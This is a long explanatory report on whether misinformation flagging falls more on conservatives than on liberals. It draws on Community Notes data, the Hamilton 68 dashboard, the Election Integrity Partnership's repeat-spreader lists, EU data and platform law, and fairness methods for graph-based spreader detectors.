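Website ratings cannot show whether a particular post is misleading, so Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used X's Community Notes, which need support from raters who usually disagree.

They took the English-language notes that volunteers wrote between January 2023 and June 2024 to flag English-language posts as misleading. They inferred each post author's politics from the politicians the author followed and from a statistical model of the author's wider follows. Where those two methods disagreed or one was missing, they used a language model to infer the author's politics from their last 500 tweets. They kept only authors whom at least two methods placed on the same side, which left 218,382 notes on posts by 39,140 people.

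| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes that raters approved | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Approved notes | 13,658 | 5,911 |

Republicans received 2.3 times as many approved notes as Democrats. The ratio depends somewhat on how researchers infer people's politics. It is 1.7 with the politician-based method alone and 2.1 with the statistical model alone.

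Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many approved notes as Democrats' posts because volunteers proposed 1.5 times as many notes on them and raters were 1.5 times as likely to approve those notes. After the researchers adjusted for topic and for the author's verified status, followers and number of tweets, the odds of approval were still 63% higher for notes on Republicans' posts.

Renault and colleagues tested two explanations that would make the 2.3 figure an artifact. One was that Republicans post more on X. They drew 474,394 English posts from 2014 to 2024 that contained the word "the" and estimated each author's politics. The Republican share of posts rose considerably after Elon Musk bought the company, but Democrats still posted more.

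Republicans' posts were the target of 60% of proposed notes and 70% of approved ones, which need support from both sides. If the volunteers were mostly Democrats flagging their opponents, that share should have shrunk at the approval stage, because partisan complaints would fail.

### Who looks for the misleading posts

Science 2.0's *Social Media Savvy Democrats Request Community Notes on Twitter Twice as Often* objects that the study shows only that Republicans are caught more often. The objection is reasonable for the part of the gap that comes from proposals. Suppose each side publishes 1,000 posts that a balanced group would call misleading, and volunteers propose notes on 300 of the Republicans' posts and 200 of the Democrats'. If both sides' proposed notes are approved at the same rate, Republicans would receive 1.5 times as many notes for the same behavior.

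Volunteers tend to write notes for their own side. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) estimated the positions of raters and notes from 212.9 million ratings and found that 71.2% of notes fall in their author's own camp, compared with 50% expected by chance.

However, searching one side harder should also turn up weaker cases and lower that side's approval rate, and notes on Republicans' posts had the higher rate. Hostile notes on a few famous Democrats do not explain the gap in approval rates either. Volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts and raters approved 13, but leaving him out would raise the Democrats' rate only from 6.78% to 6.84%. If volunteers had proposed equal numbers of notes on each side and the approval rates had stayed the same, Republicans would still have received about 1.5 times as many approved notes as Democrats.

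The check on how much each side posts also doesn't account for how many people see each post. A widely seen post has more chances to attract a note, so reach could explain some of the extra proposals. Sander van der Linden, in Jackson's collection, cites research that found engagement on X shifted toward Republican accounts after Musk endorsed Donald Trump. That shift came just after the study's data end, but he and others also point to greater amplification of conservatives in earlier years.

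A later study by Chuai and colleagues found a much smaller difference in the same direction. In their data, posts for which X users had requested a note came slightly more often from Democratic-leaning authors, while those that later received notes leaned slightly Republican. The odds of a note were about 11% higher for the most Republican-leaning authors than for the most Democratic-leaning ones. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2.3 because Chuai and colleagues counted all proposed notes, approved or not. They also adjusted for the author's exposure to false claims by politicians, which is closely related to politics, so the adjustment could remove much of the gap.

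### What agreement between raters means

Community Notes requires agreement between groups of volunteers, not between the two halves of the American public. X's algorithm infers who disagrees with whom from the ratings alone and places all the volunteers on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos found that using two lines predicts ratings better. They interpret one as left against right and the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news.

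They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically. Of these, X published 71.5% of the notes that divided raters least on the second line, and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Published notes therefore usually have support both from people who trust institutions and from people who do not, so they are harder to dismiss as the verdict of a left-leaning establishment.

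But this also means published notes cover only a narrow sample of misleading posts. X published 27.2% of notes about scams, 9.0% of those about COVID-19 and vaccines, and 6.7% of those about immigration. False claims that one side firmly defends will mostly be missing from the 2.3 figure, and the published notes can't show which party makes more of them.

The raters show little sign of favoring the left. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* found that citing a left-biased source lowered a note's perceived helpfulness by 1.29% on average, compared with 0.60% for a right-biased source. Left-leaning raters would probably have penalized right-biased sources more.

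The study's data end in June 2024, and AI programs have since begun to write notes. Raters approved 18.0% of the AI-written notes in the first seven months, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes, according to R Street Institute. So the study's figure of 2.3 may not hold for the current mix of notes.

### Who decides what is false

Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson, also in Jackson's collection, explain why many conservatives find this research unconvincing. If the people who classify content are biased, a finding of unbiased enforcement shows only that platforms apply biased labels consistently. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute adds that 90% of misinformation experts in a 2023 Harvard survey leaned left.

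Weak labels get into published work. NewsBusters, a conservative media-watch site, criticized a study by Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond which concluded that American conservatives are worse than liberals at telling political truths from falsehoods. It objected that many of the "false" headlines came from satire sites such as the Babylon Bee, and that the researchers paid gig workers 15 cents each to decide which party a statement helped. FACTOID has the same problem with satire.

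The Republican-only ratings in the Nature study are a good reply to the charge of party bias, but they measure how trustworthy a site seemed to panel members, not whether its articles were accurate. People may rate a site lower because they have never heard of it, so small conservative outlets could get lower scores even from Republicans.

The Community Notes study does not use site ratings, but it has a different weakness because it relies on volunteers. A critic who blames bias would need separate explanations for the labels from Republican panelists and the approvals from raters who usually disagree with each other. The simpler explanation is that the conservative accounts in these samples did share more misinformation.

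### False claims without links

If the left made most of the false claims that site ratings miss, such as doctored photos and invented quotations, link-based studies would exaggerate the difference between the sides.

*Visual Misinformation on Facebook* tested this with images. The researchers collected 13.7 million posts from public pages and groups between August and October 2020, covering nearly all engagement with public US political content on Facebook. In a random sample of 1,000 political images, 23% contained misinformation. Texas A&M (2023) reports that 39% of right-leaning posts did, against 5% of left-leaning ones. This gap is larger than the fourfold difference in links, so the image data don't support the argument that the left's falsehoods went uncounted. However, the images come from the three months before one election, and the researchers themselves decided which were misleading.

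Some misinformation on the left shows up in link data. *Partisan Asymmetries in Exposure to Misinformation* (2022) found that conservatives shared more misinformation than liberals, but that very partisan liberals shared more than moderate ones. According to the paper, collecting tweets by keyword may have favored pro-science content.

### The topic, the period and the rule

Among approved notes, Republicans wrote 81.9% of the flagged posts about health but 63.7% of those about the economy, ratios of about 4.5 to 1 and 1.8 to 1. Across the five topic groups in the study, the size of the gap varies a great deal but its direction stays the same.

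The period studied also matters. Reason points out that Trump supporters were bound to share more claims of a stolen election in 2020, and suggests that Democrats shared more dubious excuses after Hillary Clinton lost in 2016. Reason gives no data for this, and the datasets from 2016 and 2018 show the same conservative lean as the later ones. But the gap has not been constant. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) found that Republican members of Congress became increasingly likely to link to untrustworthy sites on Twitter. Rand has said that the findings come from a particular period and from people who are not representative of Americans, and that his argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation.

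A rule against incivility could reverse the gap. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.3 million messages by members of Congress from 2009 to 2019 and found that a standard classifier rated the statements liberals retweeted as more toxic than those conservatives retweeted. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (Biswas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that 47.1% of Democratic state legislators on Twitter had posted something uncivil in 2020 and 2021, compared with 32.6% of Republican ones. The Democrats also tweeted about twice as much per person, which gave them more chances to post something uncivil. Still, a platform that flagged any account with one uncivil post would have flagged a larger share of the Democrats.

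None of this shows why conservatives shared more misinformation. The Nature paper notes that they may have seen more of it, perhaps because conservative politicians shared more. Those politicians may have had an incentive, since Biswas and colleagues estimate that posting low-credibility content brought Republican legislators more attention and Democratic legislators less.

### Outside the United States

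The evidence from other countries covers sharing much better than it covers sanctions. The 16-country experiment tested only claims about COVID-19 and could not measure suspensions. The Nature paper also cites Twitter data in which conservative politicians in Britain and Germany linked to lower-quality news sites than liberal politicians did.

*Global Misinformation Spillovers in the Vaccination Debate* found that 26% of the sites people linked to in anti-vaccine communities were on lists of low-credibility sources, compared with 2.4% among other users. Twitter had also suspended a much larger share of the anti-vaccine accounts in every country studied. However, the study grouped people by their views on vaccines, not by party, so it cannot show whether left and right fared differently.

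The 2.3 ratio covers only posts in English, and Community Notes may work differently elsewhere. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) points out that X developed the system in the United States, where a single left–right scale describes political disagreement well. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a comparison of 13 countries by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, which found that X's scale matched left and right but also partly captured hostility to elites, and that the system does too little about polarizing posts around elections. Small languages may have too few notes to compare parties. Only 1,921 of the 2.3 million notes that Andreou and Sirivianos analyzed were in Greek.

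### What this means for a detector

A platform could find out how much of a gap in flags between political groups comes from the labels by scoring the same accounts twice, once with fact-checkers' ratings of websites and once with ratings by Republicans only. If the gap remains with the Republicans' ratings, it is unlikely to come from raters' party loyalties.

Different behaviour can explain why a detector flags more accounts on one side, but it cannot justify a gap in false positive rates, because those rates cover only people who did not spread misinformation. In the invented example, Trump supporters who share little low-quality news behave like Biden supporters who share little, so they should not be suspended more often because other Trump supporters share a lot. A link-based detector is especially likely to make this mistake because it can flag people for what their friends post.

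To measure bias in the detector, a platform would compare how often it flags accounts on each political side that have not shared misinformation. These accounts are hard to identify because an account with no links to low-rated sites may have linked to bad sites that nobody rated. If links to unrated bad sites are more common on one side, some of that side's apparent false positives will be real spreaders.

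Published notes cannot fill the gap, because a post without one is not necessarily accurate. When a detector flags an account that has never received a note, the flag may be a mistake, or the account may be spreading misinformation that the volunteers missed.

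## What has happened when accounts were listed or penalised as spreaders?

The best-documented list built from network links is Hamilton 68, a public website that ran from August 2017 to December 2018. It tracked 600 Twitter accounts that its makers had tied to Russian influence efforts, and showed the hashtags, topics and web links those accounts had used most in the past 48 hours. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American non-profit that hosted the site, never published the names of the accounts.

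### How accounts got onto Hamilton 68

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* describes three starting points:

- People who spread disinformation in step with RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets. The makers tried to remove anyone who had only passed it on casually.
- Openly pro-Russian users, together with a large network found among their followers that tweeted the same themes.
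- Accounts that seemed to use bots to boost others, or to benefit from such boosting.

Each of these networks contained thousands of accounts, so the makers scored the accounts and kept the most relevant. One score counted the interactions an account received from others in the network, and another counted those it sent to them. A third, "in-groupness", compared an account's interactions inside the network with those outside it. Accounts with high in-groupness were the most similar to the ones the makers had started from. The full calculation could take months, so the makers trained a machine-learning model to approximate it.

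As a simplified example of how this could go wrong, suppose a retired American sends 90 of every 100 retweets and replies to other Trump supporters. If all of those supporters are in the network because they follow pro-Russian accounts, the retired American's in-groupness is 0.9, even if that person has never shared anything from RT.

The list's makers estimated that it was at least 98% accurate, which left up to 12 accounts that might not be relevant. But they defined relevant accounts broadly, to include accounts that Russia probably controlled, "patriotic" users with little or no connection to the Russian government, and people influenced by either group, who might not know they were part of a pro-Russian network. The list could therefore include an ordinary American without the makers counting it as an error.

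Many readers learned about the list from headlines that left out this distinction. In *Twitter Files*, Soave (2023) quotes a Politico headline, "The Russian Bots Are Coming." Fortune (2017) described the accounts as a mixture of bots and "trolls".

### Twitter's own check

In late 2017, Twitter worked out which accounts were on the list by looking at the data that the dashboard requested from Twitter's servers. The results became public in January 2023, when Racket News published internal Twitter emails in *Move Over, Jayson Blair*.

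Twitter counted 644 accounts on the list, and 36 of them, about 6%, had registered in Russia. Many of the 36 had ties to RT. Between a fifth and a third of the list consisted of spammy or nearly dead accounts with little reach. Most of the others belonged to real people, largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. They included the conservative writer David Horowitz, the editor of the progressive site Consortium News, and a British satirist. Twitter's policy chief followed the satirist and could not remember the account ever tweeting about Russia.

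Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, wrote that the list wrongly labelled "legitimate right-leaning accounts" as Russian bots. He proposed telling its makers that Twitter would publish the list if they did not. Colleagues advised caution, and Twitter said nothing publicly, although its spokespeople urged reporters off the record to avoid the story. Some people on the list learned of it only in 2023, when a journalist contacted them.

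The registration figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Russian operatives who pose as Americans would avoid registering in Russia, and the makers never claimed that most of the accounts were Russian. The satirist's inclusion is a more serious problem, since someone who rarely or never mentions Russia would be hard to include based on their own posts. That suggests the method sometimes picked people by their connections. But the 98% figure remains untested, because Twitter checked the accounts for signs of automation and Russian origin, not for relevance as the makers defined it.

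Racket News calls the project a scam. Twitter's staff thought it was misleading, according to the emails, but the emails don't show that its makers knew it was false. The makers had said publicly that some people on the list were taking part unknowingly.

### The makers' reply

In a fact sheet quoted by The Washington Times (2023), the makers of the Hamilton 68 dashboard replied that they had never claimed the network consisted of "Russian bots". The reply is mostly fair. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, published about six months after the launch, had already explained that the site did not "track bots". But the original methodology did name bots as one of its three networks. By 2018 Clint Watts, a co-founder, had told BuzzFeed that the bot narrative was "overdone", according to FPRI's *Fox Fellow Clint Watts Quoted in the Nation* (2018).

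The Alliance for Securing Democracy also points out that some of the people named in 2023 had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state accounts often retweet. Only contributing to RT is a direct connection, since nobody controls who reposts their employer's articles.

The fact sheet is least convincing on how the accounts were checked. The original methodology describes a manual review of the final list, but in the fact sheet the team acknowledges that it did not individually review or verify every account. Both could be true if the review was a quick search for obvious noise, but that would be weak evidence for a claim of 98% accuracy.

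The makers' strongest defence is that they never gave the list to anyone who could have used it to remove or silence people. Racket News reports that people on the list were angry and shocked, but it describes no suspension that resulted from the list. It mainly alleges harm to public debate, because reporters used the dashboard to attribute American arguments to Russia. One of these arguments concerned #ReleaseTheMemo, a campaign to publish a Republican memo about surveillance. The makers note that Twitter later found more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts it had tied to foreign operations, but they concluded at the time that Russian-linked accounts were a very small part of the total.

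The successor, Hamilton 2.0, follows only official and state-backed accounts, whose owners are publicly known. It therefore does not have to infer anything from links, but it also cannot find covert operations.

### Twenty-one repeat spreaders

The Election Integrity Partnership judged accounts by their own posts and named them. It was a collaboration between research groups at Stanford and the University of Washington, the analysis company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. During the 2020 US election, its analysts logged false or misleading stories about voting as tickets in a project-management program and sent some of the tickets to social media platforms.

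Shortly before the 2020 US election, the Election Integrity Partnership's *Repeat Offenders* (2020) listed 20 Twitter accounts. Each had written at least three tweets about any of 43 misleading stories, with each tweet retweeted at least 1,000 times. The post withheld the names of nearly all the unverified accounts. It urged platforms to consider stronger sanctions, such as labels on accounts that repeatedly share misleading information about voting.

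The Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021) listed 21 "repeat spreaders", each of whom had written tweets with more than 1,000 retweets in at least ten of 153 incidents. The actor James Woods came first with 27 incidents, followed by the website The Gateway Pundit with 25 and Donald Trump Jr. with 24. President Trump appeared in 21 incidents, but his tweets about them had about 1.9 million retweets. The report printed the handles of all 21 spreaders, including six unverified accounts.

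All 21 accounts on the list were on the political right. The researchers determined this with a graph of influential accounts that linked two accounts if at least seven users had each retweeted both of them 20 times or more. The graph split into a right-leaning and a left-leaning community, but the researchers did not use it to choose whom to name. Hamilton 68, by contrast, could list someone because of their position in the network.

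Influential right-leaning accounts were retweeted 17.8 million times across the incidents, compared with 1.9 million for left-leaning ones. Most of the leading accounts on the left were involved in only one or two false stories, and many of their tweets were fact-checks.

Counting tweets about a false story can also pick up the people who refute it. The researchers found about 68% of their 21.9 million tweets by searching for keywords, which match both supporters and critics of a claim. The effect shows up in their ranking of websites, which counts the incidents in which at least 500 tweets or retweets linked to a site:

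| Website | Incidents | Retweets | Share of tweets from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gateway Pundit | 46 | 840,740 | 0.1% |
| Breitbart | 26 | 394,689 | 0.9% |
| The Washington Post | 18 | 74,360 | 84.8% |
| CNN | 10 | 100,642 | 89.3% |

The last column covers only tweets by influential users whom the researchers could place on one side. The Washington Post ranks fourth on the full list, just below YouTube, mostly because people cited it to debunk the stories. A platform that penalized sites by this count would have penalized the Post mostly for its fact-checking.

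The list of accounts had the same weakness in principle, since an account could have qualified with ten viral debunkings, but this does not seem to have happened. For the earlier list, the researchers reported that every account had added misleading framing to a story.

A better objection is that the list may depend on which stories the researchers studied. Election officials, civil society groups such as the NAACP, and the partnership's own analysts submitted the reports. Of the 153 incidents, 110 involved claims that undermined trust in the result, which the losing side had more reason to make. The researchers acknowledged that the all-conservative list might partly reflect their process for finding incidents. The list is good evidence about who spread election rumors in 2020 but weaker evidence about who spreads misinformation in general.

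### Inquiries and lawsuits

The partnership itself later faced accusations of censorship. In November 2023 a House Judiciary Committee staff report alleged that the federal government had worked with universities to censor Americans. The Maine Wire (2023) quotes a July 2020 email from the report, in which a member of the partnership wrote that it was set up "at the request of DHS/CISA", meaning the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency.

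The email is evidence that the government helped create the partnership. It does not show that anyone forced a platform to remove a post, which was the central question in court.

Critics also accused the partnership of having 22 million tweets censored. Renée DiResta, one of its leaders, rejects this in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026), and the partnership's own report supports her. The researchers collected 22 million tweets, including the fact-checks, to study the 153 incidents. By DiResta's account, platforms took no action on about two thirds of the tickets they received, and usually added a label when they did act.

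In May 2023 America First Legal, a conservative legal group, sued researchers and institutions behind the project on behalf of Jim Hoft, founder of The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist. The group's *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory* described the project as a "mass-surveillance and censorship program". In December 2024 Judge Terry Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents, but he dismissed the case on July 1, 2026, because they could not trace what had happened to their accounts back to the researchers.

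Hines's content appeared in one ticket, according to DiResta, and the analyst who reviewed it marked it out of scope. There was more evidence about Hoft. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* quotes the judge's finding that 19 tickets involved his site, The Gateway Pundit, and that some included recommendations to remove its posts. The platforms sometimes replied that they had found no violation, sometimes that they had acted, and sometimes that they had already labeled the post.

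The site was second on the list of repeat spreaders, and Twitter suspended Hoft's account in February 2021. But the documents contained no communication between the partnership and Twitter about Hoft or the site in the lead-up, and nobody has shown that the list caused the suspension.

DiResta was a defendant and Techdirt openly sides with the defendants, but the ruling is hard to dismiss as biased in their favour. In 2023 the same judge restricted contact between federal agencies and social media companies in a related case, writing that it arguably involved the most massive attack on free speech in American history. The Supreme Court threw that case out in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue.

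Doughty had dismissed the case without prejudice, which leaves room for a new suit. Hines appealed and Hoft did not. The Fifth Circuit, a conservative appeals court, affirmed the dismissal on November 24, 2026 (DiResta, *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, 2026). The radio host Wayne Allyn Root dropped a separate suit against Stanford and several platforms in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Conservative Radio Host Ends Suit Against Stanford, Meta, TikTok*, 2026).

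None of these rulings decided whether the 21 accounts deserved to be on the list, because the cases were about whether the researchers had caused platforms to silence people. The cases were still expensive for the researchers. DiResta says Stanford spent millions on its defence. Stanford also shut down the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she had worked.

### Facebook's penalty for repeat sharers

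Facebook penalized accounts without publishing a list. It had already been limiting the reach of posts that fact-checkers had debunked, and of pages and groups that kept sharing them. In May 2021 it extended the penalty to personal accounts. According to Facebook's *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021), the company would show all of a person's posts to fewer people if they repeatedly shared content that its fact-checking partners had rated. The announcement did not specify how many times counted as "repeatedly".

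The score was based on what a person had shared, so nobody could lose reach merely because of their friends or follows. However, the penalty also applied to posts that had nothing to do with misinformation. Poynter, a journalism institute, noted that if somebody shared election falsehoods, fewer people would see their vacation photos too.

Penalising accounts as spreaders could affect a lot of harmless content, since even the superspreaders DeVerna and colleagues identified typically shared far more ordinary links than low-credibility ones.

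In 2021 campaigners claimed that 12 people were responsible for 73% of the vaccine misinformation on Facebook. Bickert (2021), in *How We’re Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders*, replied for the company that no evidence supported this and that focusing on so few people distracted from a complex problem. Facebook had an interest in a smaller figure, because a larger one implied that it could have solved the problem by closing a few accounts. It had nonetheless removed more than three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to the 12.

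In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and stop demoting fact-checked posts there. The penalty for repeat sharers was based on fact-checkers' ratings, so ending the program removed its basis. Meta chose to replace fact-checking with user-written notes similar to Community Notes.

### European data protection law

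The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, treats political opinions as sensitive data. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals them unless an exception applies, such as when the person has given explicit consent or has clearly made the data public.

Data can be sensitive even if it reveals an opinion only indirectly. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a spouse's name can be sensitive because it may reveal someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a list of the accounts a person follows could be sensitive because researchers such as Mosleh and Rand use such lists to estimate people's politics.

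Someone who posts party slogans on an open profile has probably made their politics public. This is less clear if a program can infer their leaning only by comparing the accounts they follow with those followed by thousands of others. A platform that tests its detector for political bias faces the same problem, because it must estimate each account's leaning. The GDPR has an exception for scientific research, but it must be based on EU or national law and include safeguards, so a company cannot assume the exception covers routine checks.

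Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. It has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorizes. Suspending a journalist's main account might well be serious enough, while showing a person's vacation photos to fewer friends probably is not.

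In December 2023 the Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rule could also cover a company that sold spreader scores to platforms. The company could not avoid it just by leaving the final decision to its customers.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

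The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or demote content, or suspend an account, because they consider the content illegal or against their rules. The statement must include the facts behind the decision and any use of automated tools. Users of all but the smallest platforms have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform cannot rely on software alone to decide the complaint. Users can also go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding.

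These rights would matter a great deal for a detector with many false positives. In the earlier example of 100,000 accounts, if every flagged user complained, around ten in eleven complaints could be justified.

It would be easier to give flagged users reasons with LoCred, whose scores can be traced to particular reshares, than with node2vec, from which they would learn very little about what they did wrong.

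A platform might argue that a spreader score is only one input to its ranking, not a penalty for breaking a rule. It might then owe users only a general description of how its recommendations work. The strength of a person's right to appeal could therefore depend on how the platform describes the score.

### The position in the United States

Recent American disputes have mostly been about the government's role. In March 2026 the Justice Department settled the case that the Supreme Court had thrown out. According to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the settlement permanently bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from coercing social media companies to remove content. It does not restrict platforms that choose to score their users.

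The legal status of outside researchers is less settled. According to Scientific American, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision did not declare their flagging of posts to be protected speech.

Regulators have also put pressure on the firms whose ratings are the source of many of the labels. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closed its investigation of NewsGuard in April 2026, after three advertising agencies agreed not to collude in using such ratings. That agreement covers where companies buy ads, so it does not stop a platform from using the ratings to label accounts. NewsGuard has sued the FTC and has appealed after being refused a preliminary injunction.

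## Can a detector be made fairer, and at what cost?

Deleting political leaning from a detector's input stops it from flagging people by their politics only if nothing else in the input reveals that leaning.

### Hiding politics from the detector

Suppose 20 people form two clusters and mostly follow others in their own cluster. Four of them are spreaders.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
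| Right-leaning spreaders | 4 | 0 |
| Right-leaning non-spreaders | 5 | 1 |
| Left-leaning non-spreaders | 1 | 9 |

A crude detector with data on everyone's politics could catch all four spreaders by flagging the ten right-leaning people. It would wrongly flag all six right-leaning non-spreaders and none of the left-leaning ones. Without the political data, it could flag everyone in cluster 1 instead. It would still catch all four spreaders, and it would wrongly flag five of the six right-leaning non-spreaders (83%) and one of the ten left-leaning ones (10%).

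Neo and colleagues found much the same on Reddit, where deleting political leaning hardly changed VGOD's recall gap. A developer could also delete the links and other features that reveal politics, but that would leave a link-based detector with almost no information.

### Changing the links

Neo and colleagues also tested five fairness methods with their detectors. Two of them, FairWalk and EDITS, change the data before training.

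FairWalk is a version of node2vec that picks a political side first and then a neighbour on that side. An ordinary random walk is about equally likely to step to any neighbour. If an account has nine left-leaning neighbours and one right-leaning one, an ordinary walk steps to the right-leaning neighbour 10% of the time, and FairWalk does so 50% of the time. FairWalk changes nothing for an account whose neighbours all share the same politics. The detectors used the resulting embeddings in place of the accounts' own features.

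EDITS adjusts the features and adds or removes links to make the data less biased between the groups. The table gives AUCs and recall gaps, in percentage points, from Neo and colleagues' runs. Their results differ slightly from those of the later rerun by Chang and colleagues.

| Graph | Detector | AUC, unchanged | AUC, FairWalk | AUC, EDITS | Gap, unchanged | Gap, FairWalk | Gap, EDITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
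| Twitter | CoLA | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Twitter | CONAD | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 27.8 |
| Twitter | DOMINANT | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 27.8 |
| Twitter | VGOD | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 14.4 |
| Reddit | CoLA | 0.45 | 0.50 | – | 3.2 | 0.3 | – |
| Reddit | CONAD | 0.61 | 0.52 | – | 5.5 | 2.8 | – |
| Reddit | DOMINANT | 0.61 | 0.52 | – | 5.7 | 2.5 | – |
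| Reddit | VGOD | 0.72 | 0.67 | – | 47.2 | 29.5 | – |

The 3.2 for CoLA on Reddit assumes that the paper swapped two of its figures, as seems likely.

FairWalk narrowed the gap in every row, but mostly by making the detectors worse. DOMINANT's AUC on Reddit, for example, fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The most encouraging result was VGOD on Reddit, which lost over a third of its gap and kept most of its accuracy, but the remaining gap of almost 30 points is very large.

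EDITS was designed to make detectors fairer, but on Twitter it widened DOMINANT's recall gap from 4.4 points to 27.8, while making DOMINANT much more accurate. Neo and colleagues suspect that EDITS evens out the features in general instead of the differences tied to politics. On Reddit, EDITS ran out of memory, probably because it needed to add about 97 million links to a graph that had 1.2 million.

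FairWalk had a very different effect on detectors that normally ignore links. When isolation forest used FairWalk's embeddings, its AUC on Reddit rose from 0.58 to 0.73, but its recall gap also rose, from 9.5 points to 42.8. On Twitter, its AUC rose from 0.46 to 0.70 and its gap from 1.5 points to 14.5. So the embeddings still contained enough information to find spreaders, and much more reliably on one side than the other. The tests do not include ordinary node2vec embeddings, which might have produced a larger gap.

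### A penalty during training

The other three methods add a fairness penalty to the number that training tries to minimize. The simplest penalizes a link between politics and the detector's reconstruction errors, which determine whom it flags. Write err(i) for the error on account i, and s(i) for its politics, 1 for right-leaning and 0 for left-leaning:

total loss = detection loss + λ × |Σᵢ err(i) × s(i)| ÷ √[Σᵢ err(i)² × Σᵢ s(i)²]

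The developer chooses λ, and a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. Suppose two right-leaning accounts have errors of 0.8 and 0.6, and two left-leaning ones have errors of 0.2 and 0.4. The penalty is λ times 1.4 ÷ √(1.2 × 2), or about 0.90λ.

The formula in the paper is flawed because it gives a penalty even when both sides have the same errors. If each side had errors of 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty would still be 0.69. It reaches zero only when every right-leaning account has an error of zero, so a very large λ would push the detector to stop flagging the right altogether. An ordinary correlation subtracts each list's average first, which gives 0.89 for the unequal errors and 0 for the equal ones. The software may subtract the averages even though the printed formula does not.

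HIN penalizes the squared difference between the two political sides' chances of being flagged. FairOD also aims to flag both sides at equal rates. Both methods add a term, with its own weight γ, that discourages the detector from reordering the accounts within each side.

On Reddit, a larger λ generally reduced both the recall gap and the AUC. Small values of γ slightly improved accuracy while also reducing the gap, but Neo and colleagues do not consider the gain substantial. CoLA's results with the penalties were erratic because it does not flag accounts by reconstruction error. For most combinations of detector and penalty, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the reduction in the gap. FairOD had the worst trade-off, and no combination had both a high AUC and a small gap.

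### Newer methods

A detector can also close the gaps by flagging everyone. The flag rate and recall are then 100% on both sides, but every non-spreader is wrongly flagged.

*FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that fairness methods for graph neural networks can end up flagging nearly everyone. On a graph of credit card users, a method named FairSIN had good fairness scores but classified almost all of them as defaulters, with a false positive rate close to 100%.

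Their own method gives each existing link a trainable weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights to mix information more evenly across groups, while another term keeps the new graph similar to the original. Its false positive rate was 39% lower than that of the best earlier fairness methods, with similar fairness. The method does not take into account whether someone's links are evidence of spreading, so on a political graph it could weaken links that help to find spreaders.

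Wang and colleagues' method, DECAF, splits each account's embedding into two parts and trains one of them to contain no information about the sensitive attribute. It also makes a copy of the graph with everyone's group switched, and penalizes the detector if switching changes the reconstruction.

| Data and protected attribute | Detector | AUC, before and after | Recall gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
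| Credit card users, age | DONE | 0.86 → 0.69 | 28.9 → 15.1 |
| Credit card users, age | DOMINANT | 0.59 → 0.53 | 12.8 → 4.9 |
| German credit clients, gender | DOMINANT | 0.56 → 0.51 | 12.1 → 3.7 |
| German credit clients, gender | GADNR | 0.55 → 0.59 | 11.2 → 16.0 |
| Bail defendants, race | GADNR | 0.59 → 0.54 | 5.8 → 2.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that DECAF consistently improves fairness with a slight loss of accuracy. The loss was much larger in the first row, where DONE's F1 fell from 73% to 41%. Fairness did not improve consistently either, since both the gap and the AUC rose in the fourth row.

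Wang and colleagues did not test political leaning. Chang and colleagues tested a detector on the two political graphs. It separates sensitive information from the rest of the embedding, and they report that it is fairer than earlier methods. But their fairness measure leaves out false positive rates, so some of the improvement could come from flagging more innocent people.

### Separate thresholds

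A platform can keep the same detector and give each political group its own threshold. Groups X and Y again have 10,000 accounts each, and spreaders make up 10% of X and 2% of Y. The detector now gives scores from 0 to 100, and any threshold has the same recall and false positive rate in both groups. X's threshold stays at 70.

| Group and threshold | Recall | Spreaders flagged | Non-spreaders flagged | Share flagged | False positive rate | Precision |
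|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X at 70 | 80% | 800 | 450 | 12.5% | 5.0% | 64% |
| Y at 70 | 80% | 160 | 490 | 6.5% | 5.0% | 25% |
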